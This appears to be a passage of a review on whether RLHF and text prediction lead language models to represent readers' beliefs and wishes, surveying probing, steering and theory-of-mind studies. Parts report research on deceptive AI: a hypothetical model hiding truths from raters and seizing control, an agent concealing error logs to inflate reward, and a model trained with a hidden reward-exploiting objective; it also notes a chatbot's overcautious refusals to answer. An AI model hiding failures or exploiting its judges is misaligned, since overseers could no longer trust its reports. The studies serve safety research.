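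Language models without feedback training, such as GPT-3 in 2020, also count as bounded pragmatic speakers. Nguyen shows that any language model qualifies if its own probabilities serve as both the base speaker and the listener. Multiplying the probabilities by themselves squares them, which leaves the most probable utterance unchanged. He calls this case trivial but useful, because it suggests improving the two components separately. Since any language model can meet the definition, meeting it is no evidence that a model represents minds. The reward model is a model of a listener only to the extent that it accurately predicts how people respond to text, and its errors over jargon, hedging and length show that this accuracy is limited.

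Even a perfect imagined listener would be part of the reward model, which is a separate network from the policy. During training, the reward model affects the policy's updates only through its scores, and the policy later answers users without it. Nguyen compares this arrangement to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. In this comparison, the starting model and the reward model together are the slow system, and training stores the results of their reasoning in the tuned model, which is the fast system. But the stored results need not include the reasoning that produced them, just as a child who has memorised the times tables can give the right product without multiplying.

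Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that the policy implicitly gives each answer a score of *β* log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)], plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The estimate of people's preferences is then part of the policy, but it is still only an estimate of which answers they prefer.

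### Why a policy might learn to predict its judges

A stronger argument doesn't depend on this algebra. If people's judgements determine the reward, a policy that can predict those judgements will get more reward than one that can't. Information about what the raters believe, what they can check and what they tend to overlook would improve its predictions.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical model called Alex. A company trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to earn rewards on a wide range of tasks. Many of the rewards come from human judgements. Cotra argues that Alex would learn to understand its raters' psychology very well, because their feedback contains a lot of information about what they look for, what they know and what biases they have. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's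 political views affect essay grades.

Alex would then have a reason to use this knowledge, because when it knows the raters are wrong, agreeing with them earns more reward than correcting them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding or playing down any discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. Hiring more thoughtful raters would remove some opportunities to earn reward this way, but it would also give Alex a reason to learn what the new raters miss.

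Cotra also concludes, more broadly, that such a model would probably try to take control from humans. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, including that Alex is capable enough to transform science and that its developers take only basic precautions. The claim about modelling raters requires only that the policy can learn about the raters and that doing so improves its reward more than simpler methods would.

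In RLHF, the policy's reward comes from the reward model, and the raters affect it only indirectly. If the reward model scores jargon more highly than the raters do, for example, a policy that has learned this would earn more reward than one that predicts the raters perfectly. Retraining the reward model can reduce such disagreements, but the policy can still earn some of its reward by learning the reward model's quirks.

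*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also raises the possibility that training on human judgements can produce a model of the people who make them. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system's developers add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. To train the reporter, people watch videos from simple cases and supply the answers.

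Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that could emerge. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

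The labels come from people, so simulating people is in one sense the right way to fit the training data. If those people never make mistakes, both reporters fit the data perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which one training would produce. If they do make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it makes the same ones.

The human simulator is hard to rule out just by changing the training. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original work, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers vary less because they depend only on what a person could see. But a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

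The human simulator is a reader-state representation in a fairly strong sense, since it tracks what a particular observer would believe given what they had seen. But it is limited evidence about RLHF, because the reporter in the example learns from labelled answers to questions, whereas an RLHF policy learns from scores. Christiano and his co-authors also look for any case in which a training method could fail, however unlikely. They show that human labels can favour a model of the labeller, but whether RLHF produces one depends on what is easiest for the policy to learn.

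### What happens when raters see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how a rater's beliefs affect the reward. A user may give ChatGPT a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages it used, but earlier theory assumed that raters could see everything that mattered about the behaviour they were judging.

Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part (*o*) of what happens (*s*). She forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about what happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this expected value in place of the actual value. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns to reward how good the work looks to her.

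In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to install two programs from a command line, and the rater reads a log. The agent can send error messages where nobody will see them. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose she values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, she values the empty log at −1.8. When an installation fails, the agent then gets more reward by hiding the error (−1.8) than by showing it (−5), even though she would value the hidden failure less if she knew about it. Showing the error gets more reward only if she is more than about 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

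Lang et al. call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when the agent gives up something valuable so that the rater won't underestimate its work. In another example, an installation produces no message when it succeeds, so a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent can get a higher reward by printing a long log proving it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read it. The team compares this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

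They prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever standard RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one. They also ran small simulations to check how sceptical the rater had to be before the agent changed its behaviour. The results matched the theory exactly for hidden errors, and in all but four cases for long logs. The theoretical result depends on the rater not knowing how the policy behaves. A perfect reasoner who did know would interpret an empty log correctly on average, and the problem would disappear.

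The policy doesn't have to represent beliefs in these examples, even though they are an explicit term in the reward in this account. There is only one rater, and her belief about an empty log never changes, so a policy that always hides errors earns as much reward as one that tracks her belief. The policy has an incentive to track beliefs only when they vary and it can detect the difference. For example, if some users write that they will check the installation themselves, the policy could earn more reward by hiding errors only from the others.

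### Rewarded behaviour without a goal, and cheap rules

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not involve reward at all. He therefore objects to the idea that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. In his example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot has no more reason to start caring about the button than about the colour of the walls. His argument covers algorithms such as PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

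One reply is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce policies that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that care about passing on their genes above everything else.

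Turner concedes that training on a wide range of tasks could favour a focus on reward, since reward is the one thing that all the tasks share. Cotra's hypothetical company trains Alex this way. Turner also writes that he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, as it does in RLHF. Cotra thinks it would be risky to rely on training to favour honesty when dishonesty consistently earns more reward.

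Turner's argument mainly concerns what a trained system aims at. A policy could represent what its reader knows because this helps it produce good answers, without aiming at anyone's approval. So although the argument gives a reason to doubt that RLHF makes models aim at raters' approval, it gives little reason to doubt that RLHF rewards them for representing readers. It is also compatible with communicative intention, since an aim such as getting the reader to understand could accompany reward as reliably as any other aim.

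RLHF may teach the policy simple rules instead of leading it to represent readers. This objection also applied to the reward model, but it applies more directly to the policy. The objective specifies only how probable each answer should be for each prompt, so any two internal mechanisms that produce the same probabilities earn the same reward. Prompts for which a rule and a representation would produce different answers, like the one about the child who thinks the Moon is a lamp, may be too rare in training for the reward to favour the representation. Even the three-cue policy could count cues without representing expertise itself.

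Simple rules become more complicated as the prompts become more varied. Cotra makes this point about text prediction. She argues that a model can't predict many kinds of text very accurately by relying on crude statistics or memorising everything, so training pushes it toward deeper principles, including an intuitive psychology. If this is right, much of the pressure to understand people comes before RLHF.

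What a model learns before RLHF also affects which rules RLHF can easily teach it. Turner suggests in a footnote that training can more easily build on what a network already does, just as someone who runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears. If text prediction has already taught the starting model to estimate how much a user knows, learning to use that estimate to choose answers may take less training than learning a separate rule for every clue. The easiest way to earn the reward would then use a representation of the user that RLHF didn't create. If the starting model has no such estimate, RLHF is more likely to produce a collection of separate rules.

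### Checkable answers and assistance games

Automatic checks give a policy much less reason to represent the reader. Suppose the reward is 1 for the correct answer to a calculation and 0 for anything else. The starting model gives a correct answer in plain language 30% of the time, a correct answer in technical language 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. With a *β* of 0.5, the best policy gives these answers 62%, 21% and 17% of the time. Correct answers become much more common, but plain ones are still exactly three times as common as technical ones. The reward neither encourages nor discourages adapting the style to the reader.

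The check also gives the policy no reason to learn a rater's mistakes, because they don't affect the result. Christiano and his co-authors make a related point about their reporter, which would have more reason to report the truth if its training answers came from the facts instead of human judgement. But some checks depend on what a person wanted. If a user asks for a sorted list without specifying the order, and the hidden test requires the largest number first, a policy that can guess what the user meant will pass more often.

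An assistance game gives a machine more reason than RLHF does to represent what a person wants. It is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work toward the same goal, but only the person starts out knowing what it is. The machine learns about the goal from what the person does. Its best strategy depends on how uncertain it still is, so it has to keep track of the goals the person might have.

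In the painkiller example, the machine would infer from the cue an 80% chance that the person is, say, a novice. Answering straight away would earn an average reward of 0.8. If the machine could first ask which kind of answer the person wants, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it would earn 0.9. Asking is worthwhile whenever the penalty is less than 0.2. A policy trained with RLHF on single answers is not rewarded for what it could learn by asking, so it has no comparable reason to keep track of its uncertainty.

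Lang and colleagues describe RLHF as a special case of the assistance problem, in which the only human actions the machine learns from are statements of preference. In the standard version, training reduces these to one score for each answer before the policy starts to learn. The policy's behaviour will therefore reflect uncertainty about what a particular person wants only if the scores reward it, and they usually don't.

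An assistance game requires a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and a wrong model leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. Lang's team tested a limited version of this idea by building the simulated rater's beliefs about unseen events into the reward learning. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in four test cases. The modified version found it in three of them, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with more than one account of what she valued, and even unlimited comparisons could not have shown which was right. The researchers also had to supply her beliefs, so the model of her mind was part of the training procedure and was not learned by the policy.

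## Representations of people inside models, before and after tuning

A model may learn to represent people from text prediction, before RLHF begins, without showing it in its answers. For example, a base model may fail to answer a beginner's question even if its internal activity reflects that the writer is a beginner. Researchers therefore examine that activity directly, and a few compare it before and after tuning.

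### How probes and steering work

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Llama-2-Chat-13B, a tuned model from Meta, uses 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. A property of the text may correspond to a pattern across many of these numbers, though a single number seldom means much.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects such a pattern. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents how much its users know about medicine. She collects messages from novices and experts, runs them through the model and records the activations at the end of each message. She then fits the formula

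*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*w*·*a* + *b*]))

so that *p* is high for experts and low for novices. Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, one per activation. The term *w*·*a* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. Only *w* and *b* change during fitting, while the language model stays as it was. If the probe then classifies new messages correctly, the activations carry information about expertise in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

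A high score can still mean very little, because the model computes its activations from the message, which may itself reveal the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites a result from information theory that no internal representation can carry more information about a property than the input does. If experts write "acetylsalicylic acid" where novices write "aspirin", a probe may succeed just because the activations preserve the words. A probe with thousands of weights can also fit coincidences in a small set of examples. To check for this, researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should bring its score on new examples down to chance.

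Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple method can predict from the surface of the text, for example by counting words. The ceiling is the best that any method could do with the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with 95% accuracy closes 88% of the gap between a word-count baseline and a 100% ceiling if the baseline is 60% accurate, but only half of it if the baseline is 90% accurate.

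Even a probe that passes these checks does not show that the model uses the information. Steering can test whether it does. While the model generates an answer, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v*, often the probe's weights, to the activations *a*, giving *a* + *Nv*. If a push toward "novice" makes the answers plainer, that direction can affect the answers. But if random directions of the same length have the same effect, the change may just reflect a general disturbance.

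Steering can mislead too, because the added push may be larger than anything that occurs when the model runs normally. A direction that can change the answer is therefore not necessarily one the model ordinarily relies on. Removing a pattern, or replacing it with the pattern from a different message, tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

### What text prediction already rewards

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argues that text prediction alone rewards a network for inferring the mental states of writers. In his account, a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and the writer chooses words to carry it out. The training data contains only the words, but the same beliefs and aims shape the whole document, so a network that infers them from the first half will predict the second half better. For example, if a text promises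 the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would say.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, including their contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions from one author, without identifying that author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles and fitted a linear probe to its activations at the fifth token. The probe identified the type of author 98% of the time.

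That figure is less impressive than it looks. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, a person could also identify the author about 98% of the time by tallying which set each of the first five propositions came from. But in this toy world, knowing the author consists only of keeping that tally, and the network learned to do it without any labels. Andreas also steered the network by starting it from the average activations for one type of author, and it then generated that author's propositions 89% of the time.

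In 2017, Radford and colleagues got a similar result with real text. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. As Andreas recounts, one of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews from a different website had high or low ratings. When the researchers fixed it at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote glowing or scathing reviews accordingly. The accuracy alone doesn't show much, because words like "awful" reveal a reviewer's attitude. That changing the unit changed what the network wrote is better evidence that the unit mattered.

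Andreas claims that a language model can represent an author's beliefs and aims, partially and with errors, and that these representations affect the text it generates. He doesn't conclude that the model is itself an agent that intends to communicate something. He writes that the encyclopedia network clearly isn't one, since the beliefs expressed in its text aren't consistent from one sample to the next. His paper opens with samples from a larger model, in which a physicist and a person who has never seen the experiment make different predictions about a falling leaf. These samples come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned, so they don't show what training on text prediction alone produces.

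His argument is about a text's author, while Bender and colleagues wrote about its reader. But a chat user writes the message and then reads the reply, so a network that infers what the writer of the message wanted has also inferred something about the reader of its reply. Text prediction could therefore produce a representation of the reader's state without any feedback from readers, if what the network learns about authors in general carries over to a user's message.

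### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether this happens for one kind of wish. People who show something they made sometimes want criticism and sometimes just want appreciation. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message, the sender first says that they don't usually share what they make but are proud of this one. In the other, the sender first asks for bluntness and says they would rather hear about the flaws now than after publishing.

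The experiment used 60 objects like the birdhouse and eight ways of expressing each wish. Kwon recorded the activations just before the model would begin its reply, after it had processed the same closing words in both versions. He trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time on the new phrasings, about the same as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. The rise suggests that the network computes the distinction gradually. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the answer, the probe scored 100% at every layer he tested.

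The probe reached 99% on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% on the tuned versions. So at least in these two models, tuning did not create the distinction between a sender who wants praise and one who wants criticism.

Only the messages that invite criticism contain a request, so the probe might detect requests instead of wishes. In a second set, every sender asks for either criticism or celebration without notes. The probe still scored between 90% and 100% across four tuned models, though word counts now reached 69%. In another version, the sender never states a wish, and the object is either a birthday present for the sender's mother or something for a portfolio. Probes on six tuned models identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time, against 65% for word counts. Kwon reports base-model results only for the original messages. Those results show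 that a base model can represent a stated wish in a way that carries over to new wording, but not that it can infer an unstated one equally well.

Tuned models did not always act on what the sender wanted. When a sender wanted recognition, Kwon measured how often the models replied without offering unrequested feedback or help.

| Tuned model | Replies without unrequested feedback | The same, with steering |
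|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Qwen models offered unrequested feedback in over a third of their replies, although a probe could identify the sender's wish perfectly. Steering toward "wants recognition" removed most of these offers. Kwon scored the replies with a list of feedback phrases, and three people who judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered gave similar results. On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction worked about as well as steering, raising the share of replies without unrequested feedback to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered that share to 45%.

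The steering results are harder to interpret than the probe results. Kwon first tried the most obvious direction, the average difference between the two groups of activations at layer 24, and it failed. He then searched across layers and found that the probe's weights at layer 30 worked. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering toward criticism produced feedback in 14 more of 24 replies than steering toward recognition did. He also tested 48 random directions for comparison, and the largest difference any of them produced was 13.

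Steering toward recognition also suppressed feedback for senders who had asked for it. The share who got it fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon believes the steering overrode the sender's actual wish with a false one, but the direction may instead mostly switch feedback off. A direction fitted only to whether replies contained feedback was almost at right angles to the one he used, which supports his reading, though he concedes that the comparison is noisy. In a separate test with senders who wanted either support or practical help, probes scored 71% to 86%, but steering did no better than random directions.

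Kwon's study is a single-author preprint that tests small open models, mostly on messages he built from templates. The largest model he probed has 32 billion parameters, and he steered none larger than 14 billion. His tuned models are the developers' released versions, which combine several kinds of training, so comparing them with base models does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

If most raters liked replies that offered help, RLHF could produce a model that represents what a person wants but offers feedback even when the person wants something else. Kwon did not test what caused this habit, and a base model might show it too.

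### What a character believes

A person's state of mind includes beliefs as well as wishes. To study beliefs, researchers have mostly used characters in stories, because the story determines what each character should believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

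Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it true. The second prediction is hard to make by counting words. If Noor doesn't see the swap, the almond statement is false from her point of view but the oat statement is true, so the network has to combine what she saw with what the statement claims.

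The probes used the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many heads carried information about what was actually in the pitcher. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so a single probe could predict whether Noor was right or mistaken.

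Zhu and colleagues then steered the model toward the pattern for "Noor thinks so, but it isn't true". Mistral's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions left it at 33%. Accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so the steering did more than push it toward one answer. On a second tuned model, DeepSeek-7B, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, because worse answers about true beliefs largely offset better answers about false ones.

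Zhu and colleagues tested no base models. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story to test 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, including base models. Probes for what was true in the story were accurate on almost every model, reaching 95% even on one with 70 million parameters. Accuracy varied much more between models for probes of what the character believed, reaching about 80% on the base version of Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which had trained on far less text.

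Tuning raised the accuracy of these probes by up to 29% in Llama-2-7B and 26% in Pythia-6.9B. The tuned Llama-2-7B outperformed the base model with nearly twice as many parameters. The improvement was marginal in Llama-2-70B, the largest model.

Meta trained the Llama-2 chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. The tuned Pythia had only supervised fine-tuning but improved by almost as much, so imitating example answers can be enough to make characters' beliefs easier to detect. For Llama-2, Bortoletto and colleagues compared only the base model and the finished chat model, so their results don't show how much RLHF contributed, if anything.

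Better probe scores also may not mean that tuning taught the model more about beliefs. The probes used only the activations at the last token, after the statement about the pitcher. A tuned model has been trained to answer questions, so it may collect the information for judging the statement at that token, while a base model may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

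The representations were also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the probes' accuracy for characters' beliefs, and so did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Probes for what was true in the story stayed at about 95% accuracy or above. With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance, which makes it unlikely that they were only fitting accidental patterns.

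Bortoletto and colleagues could also steer both kinds of model. Steering raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B answered both versions correctly from 35% to 66% in the base model and from 47% to 91% in the chat model. The base model evidently had some usable information about characters' beliefs that its unsteered answers did not reflect.

Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results with Kwon's. His probe was right 99% of the time on base models, so tuning could barely improve it, whereas the probes for characters' beliefs started much lower in small models. His base models are also newer. Web text collected since the release of ChatGPT includes conversations with chatbots, so a base model from 2024 may have picked up some effects of other models' tuning, making it a less pure example of text prediction than GPT-3 was in 2020.

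### Who the user is

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), is about users instead of characters. It presents TalkTuner, a chat interface that displays a model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change them. Of these attributes, education is the most closely related to what the user knows, though a person with a doctorate may know nothing about painkillers.

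Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations in which a user with a given attribute talked to an assistant. To each conversation they added the beginning of a sentence about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and ran the text through Llama-2-Chat-13B. Probes on the activations at the end of that phrase identified the attribute 94% to 98% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which the team took as a sign that the probes detected more than the raw text.

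Garg reanalysed these results and found that the text of the conversations alone could explain them. A classifier that used only short sequences of words or characters was right 92% to 98% of the time, and all the published accuracies fell within its margin of error. The language models had written the conversations to reveal the attribute, so identifying it took little inference. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

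A better test would change the wording between training and testing, as Kwon did. The accuracy of Garg's classifier fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. If probes on the activations kept their accuracy under the same change, that would be evidence that they detect more than wording. Probes have passed this kind of test for another property, whether a statement is true. Word patterns learned from statements comparing numbers did no better than chance on statements about Spanish translations, but probes on the activations were right 97% of the time.

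The steering results from Chen and colleagues don't depend on the probes' accuracy in the same way. For each attribute, the team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward opposite values, for example an older adult and an adolescent, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which user. Depending on the attribute, it was right on 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for probes trained on the end of the user's own message. Directions from probes trained on the added phrase worked less well for steering, even though those probes detected the attributes more accurately.

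Changing a model's estimate of who the user is can affect what it presents as fact, as well as its style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the team steered its estimate of the user toward low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. These experiments used only Llama-2-Chat-13B, so they can't show whether RLHF strengthened the effect or whether the base model already had it.

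### Traces of the reward

RLHF could also give a model a representation of what the reward favours without making it more responsive to individual readers. Luke Marks, Amir Abdullah and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). They trained probes to estimate, from a tuned model's activations, how much reward a text would have received in training, and compared these estimates with the actual feedback.

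A successful probe would show that the policy itself contains a general preference estimate, though the estimate could rest on something as simple as an answer's length. The probe also needs to be compared with a simple classifier, which may predict much of the reward from the text alone.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to favour whatever reward models were supposed to overrate. They first trained it on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for acting on some of them. The model also acted on other biases from the documents, although the training had never rewarded it for those.

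The model had apparently connected what it had read about reward models with how it should answer, since a separate rule for each rewarded habit would not explain this result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it, and three uncovered the objective, partly by examining the model's internal activity.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to act on a description of its judge, as Cotra argued the hypothetical Alex would, but Anthropic had supplied the description. An ordinary RLHF policy would have to infer its judge's biases from scores or find them described in its training text, and the experiment doesn't show how often either happens. The judge was also a reward model, not a person, and a policy could represent such a judge in detail without representing anything about what its reader believes.

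### Comparisons that would isolate RLHF

Kwon's result for stated wishes, based on two base models, is the best evidence that models learn to represent a reader's state from text prediction. The best evidence that tuning adds to these representations comes from small models and fictional characters, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced a gain of similar size. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF.

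To measure how tuning changes a model's representations of people, researchers would need to run the same probes on the model after text prediction, again after supervised fine-tuning, and again after RLHF. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of models through several stages of training, but they studied answers to false-belief questions, not activations. A useful control would be a copy of the model trained on feedback from raters who ignore who is asking. If its representations of users improved as much as those of a model whose raters paid attention to the user, the improvement would not be due to information about users in the feedback.

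Probes alone might miss the main effect of RLHF. Because RLHF rewards answers, it could change how strongly a representation of the user influences the reply without changing the representation itself. Kwon's results show that this influence can be weak in a tuned model, but he did not measure it in base models. Researchers could do so by putting his messages in a chat transcript and comparing the probabilities that the base model assigns to a reply with feedback and a reply without it.

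A more basic gap is that none of the studies varied whether the user held a mistaken belief. Kwon varied what users wanted, Chen and colleagues varied who users were, and the studies of belief varied what a fictional barista had seen.

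## Theory-of-mind tests on base and tuned models

Tests of how models behave also mostly use fictional characters. Researchers give a model a story, ask what a character believes and count the correct answers. They don't need the model's activations, so they can test closed models such as GPT-4 as well as open ones.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical item. David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct next word is "garage". In the true-belief version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so the correct word is "fridge".

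The model doesn't have to write an answer. The researchers look up the probabilities it gives to the two words and calculate

log *P*(garage) − log *P*(fridge)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.20, the result is about 0.41. A positive result counts as correct in the false-belief version, and a negative one in the true-belief version. A model that always favours the original location therefore scores 50% overall. The team also varied which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model that always chooses the location mentioned last also scores 50%.

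Even with these controls, an item's wording can influence the answer. Models favored the original location more when the last sentence said a character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said the character "looks for" it there. People showed the same tendency, about as strongly as a typical model. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers may often use "thinks" for uncertain or false beliefs, which a network could learn from text. This association favors the original location whether or not the character saw the object move, so it makes false-belief items easier and true-belief items harder.

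The item tests whether a model can reason about David, a character in the story. A test of whether the model tracks its reader's beliefs would need to make David the user. Suppose Marta has told an assistant that she moved the wine, and David then asks the same assistant how long a bottle from a warm garage takes to cool. A good reply would tell him that the wine is already in the fridge. The assistant would have to notice his mistaken belief without being asked about it, whereas the test item includes a direct question about it.

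### Early comparisons

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 without any tuning on two tests. In ToMi, a character moves an object, and the question is either factual (where the object is or was) or about a belief (where someone will look for it). With a few examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions correctly, but at most 60% of the belief questions, where guessing would get 50%. SocialIQA asks about motives and reactions in everyday situations, such as what Tracy will want to do after Aubrey has babysat her children all summer. GPT-3 chose the right answer from three options 55% of the time, more than 30 percentage points below the human score.

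In March 2023 the team added results for tuned models, including one that OpenAI had tuned on demonstrations (text-davinci-002) and one it had tuned with RLHF (text-davinci-003). Without examples in the prompt, untuned GPT-3 scored 45% on SocialIQA, the demonstration-tuned model 53% and the RLHF model 55%. Most of the improvement therefore came without RLHF. The remaining two points amount to eight of the 400 questions and could easily be due to chance.

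On ToMi, the model tuned on demonstrations scored 17 points higher than untuned GPT-3, and the RLHF model scored 19 points higher than untuned GPT-3. But tuning improved only the answers to factual questions. Accuracy on questions about beliefs stayed low, and even GPT-4 reached only 59% on them.

The SocialIQA results also depended heavily on how the team asked the questions. The scores of 53% and 55% come from comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. When the team instead listed the answers as A, B and C and asked for a letter, the RLHF model scored 60%, while the demonstrations model did no better than chance (33%). Much of that difference may be skill at answering multiple-choice questions, so using only the letter format could lead a researcher to overestimate how much RLHF improved social reasoning. GPT-4 scored 79% in this format, but its training data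 included part of a collection of tests that contains these SocialIQA questions.

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) compared the same two tuned models with GPT-3.5-Turbo (the original ChatGPT model) and GPT-4. They used 16 short stories and asked each question 20 times. This time the demonstrations model did better than the RLHF model. The reported gains imply scores of about 68% for the demonstrations model, 63% for the RLHF model, 50% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 79% for GPT-4. People scored 87%.

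The ranking changed when the researchers added two worked examples and told the models to think step by step. Text-davinci-003 rose to 83%, GPT-3.5-Turbo to 91% and GPT-4 to 100%, while the demonstrations model did not improve. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the other models to use such prompts. Worked examples without people in them also helped on the questions that text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 had originally got wrong, so the prompts probably encouraged step-by-step reasoning in general, not only reasoning about minds.

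GPT-3.5-Turbo scored poorly without this help mainly because it was cautious. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and later puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes her shoes are under her dress. GPT-3.5-Turbo often answered only that the story didn't give enough information, which the researchers marked as wrong. They suggest that this habit may come from training intended to make the model more careful. If so, tuning could lower a theory-of-mind score without removing the ability the test is meant to measure.

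### Does tuning reward cooperative communication?

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues made the broadest of the early comparisons in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave the same tests to four base models, seven tuned models and 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands. One test used false-belief stories. Another used stories in which people don't mean what they say. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them, and the child or model has to explain why she says so. The last test used beliefs about beliefs, up to five levels deep. An example with three levels is "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store".

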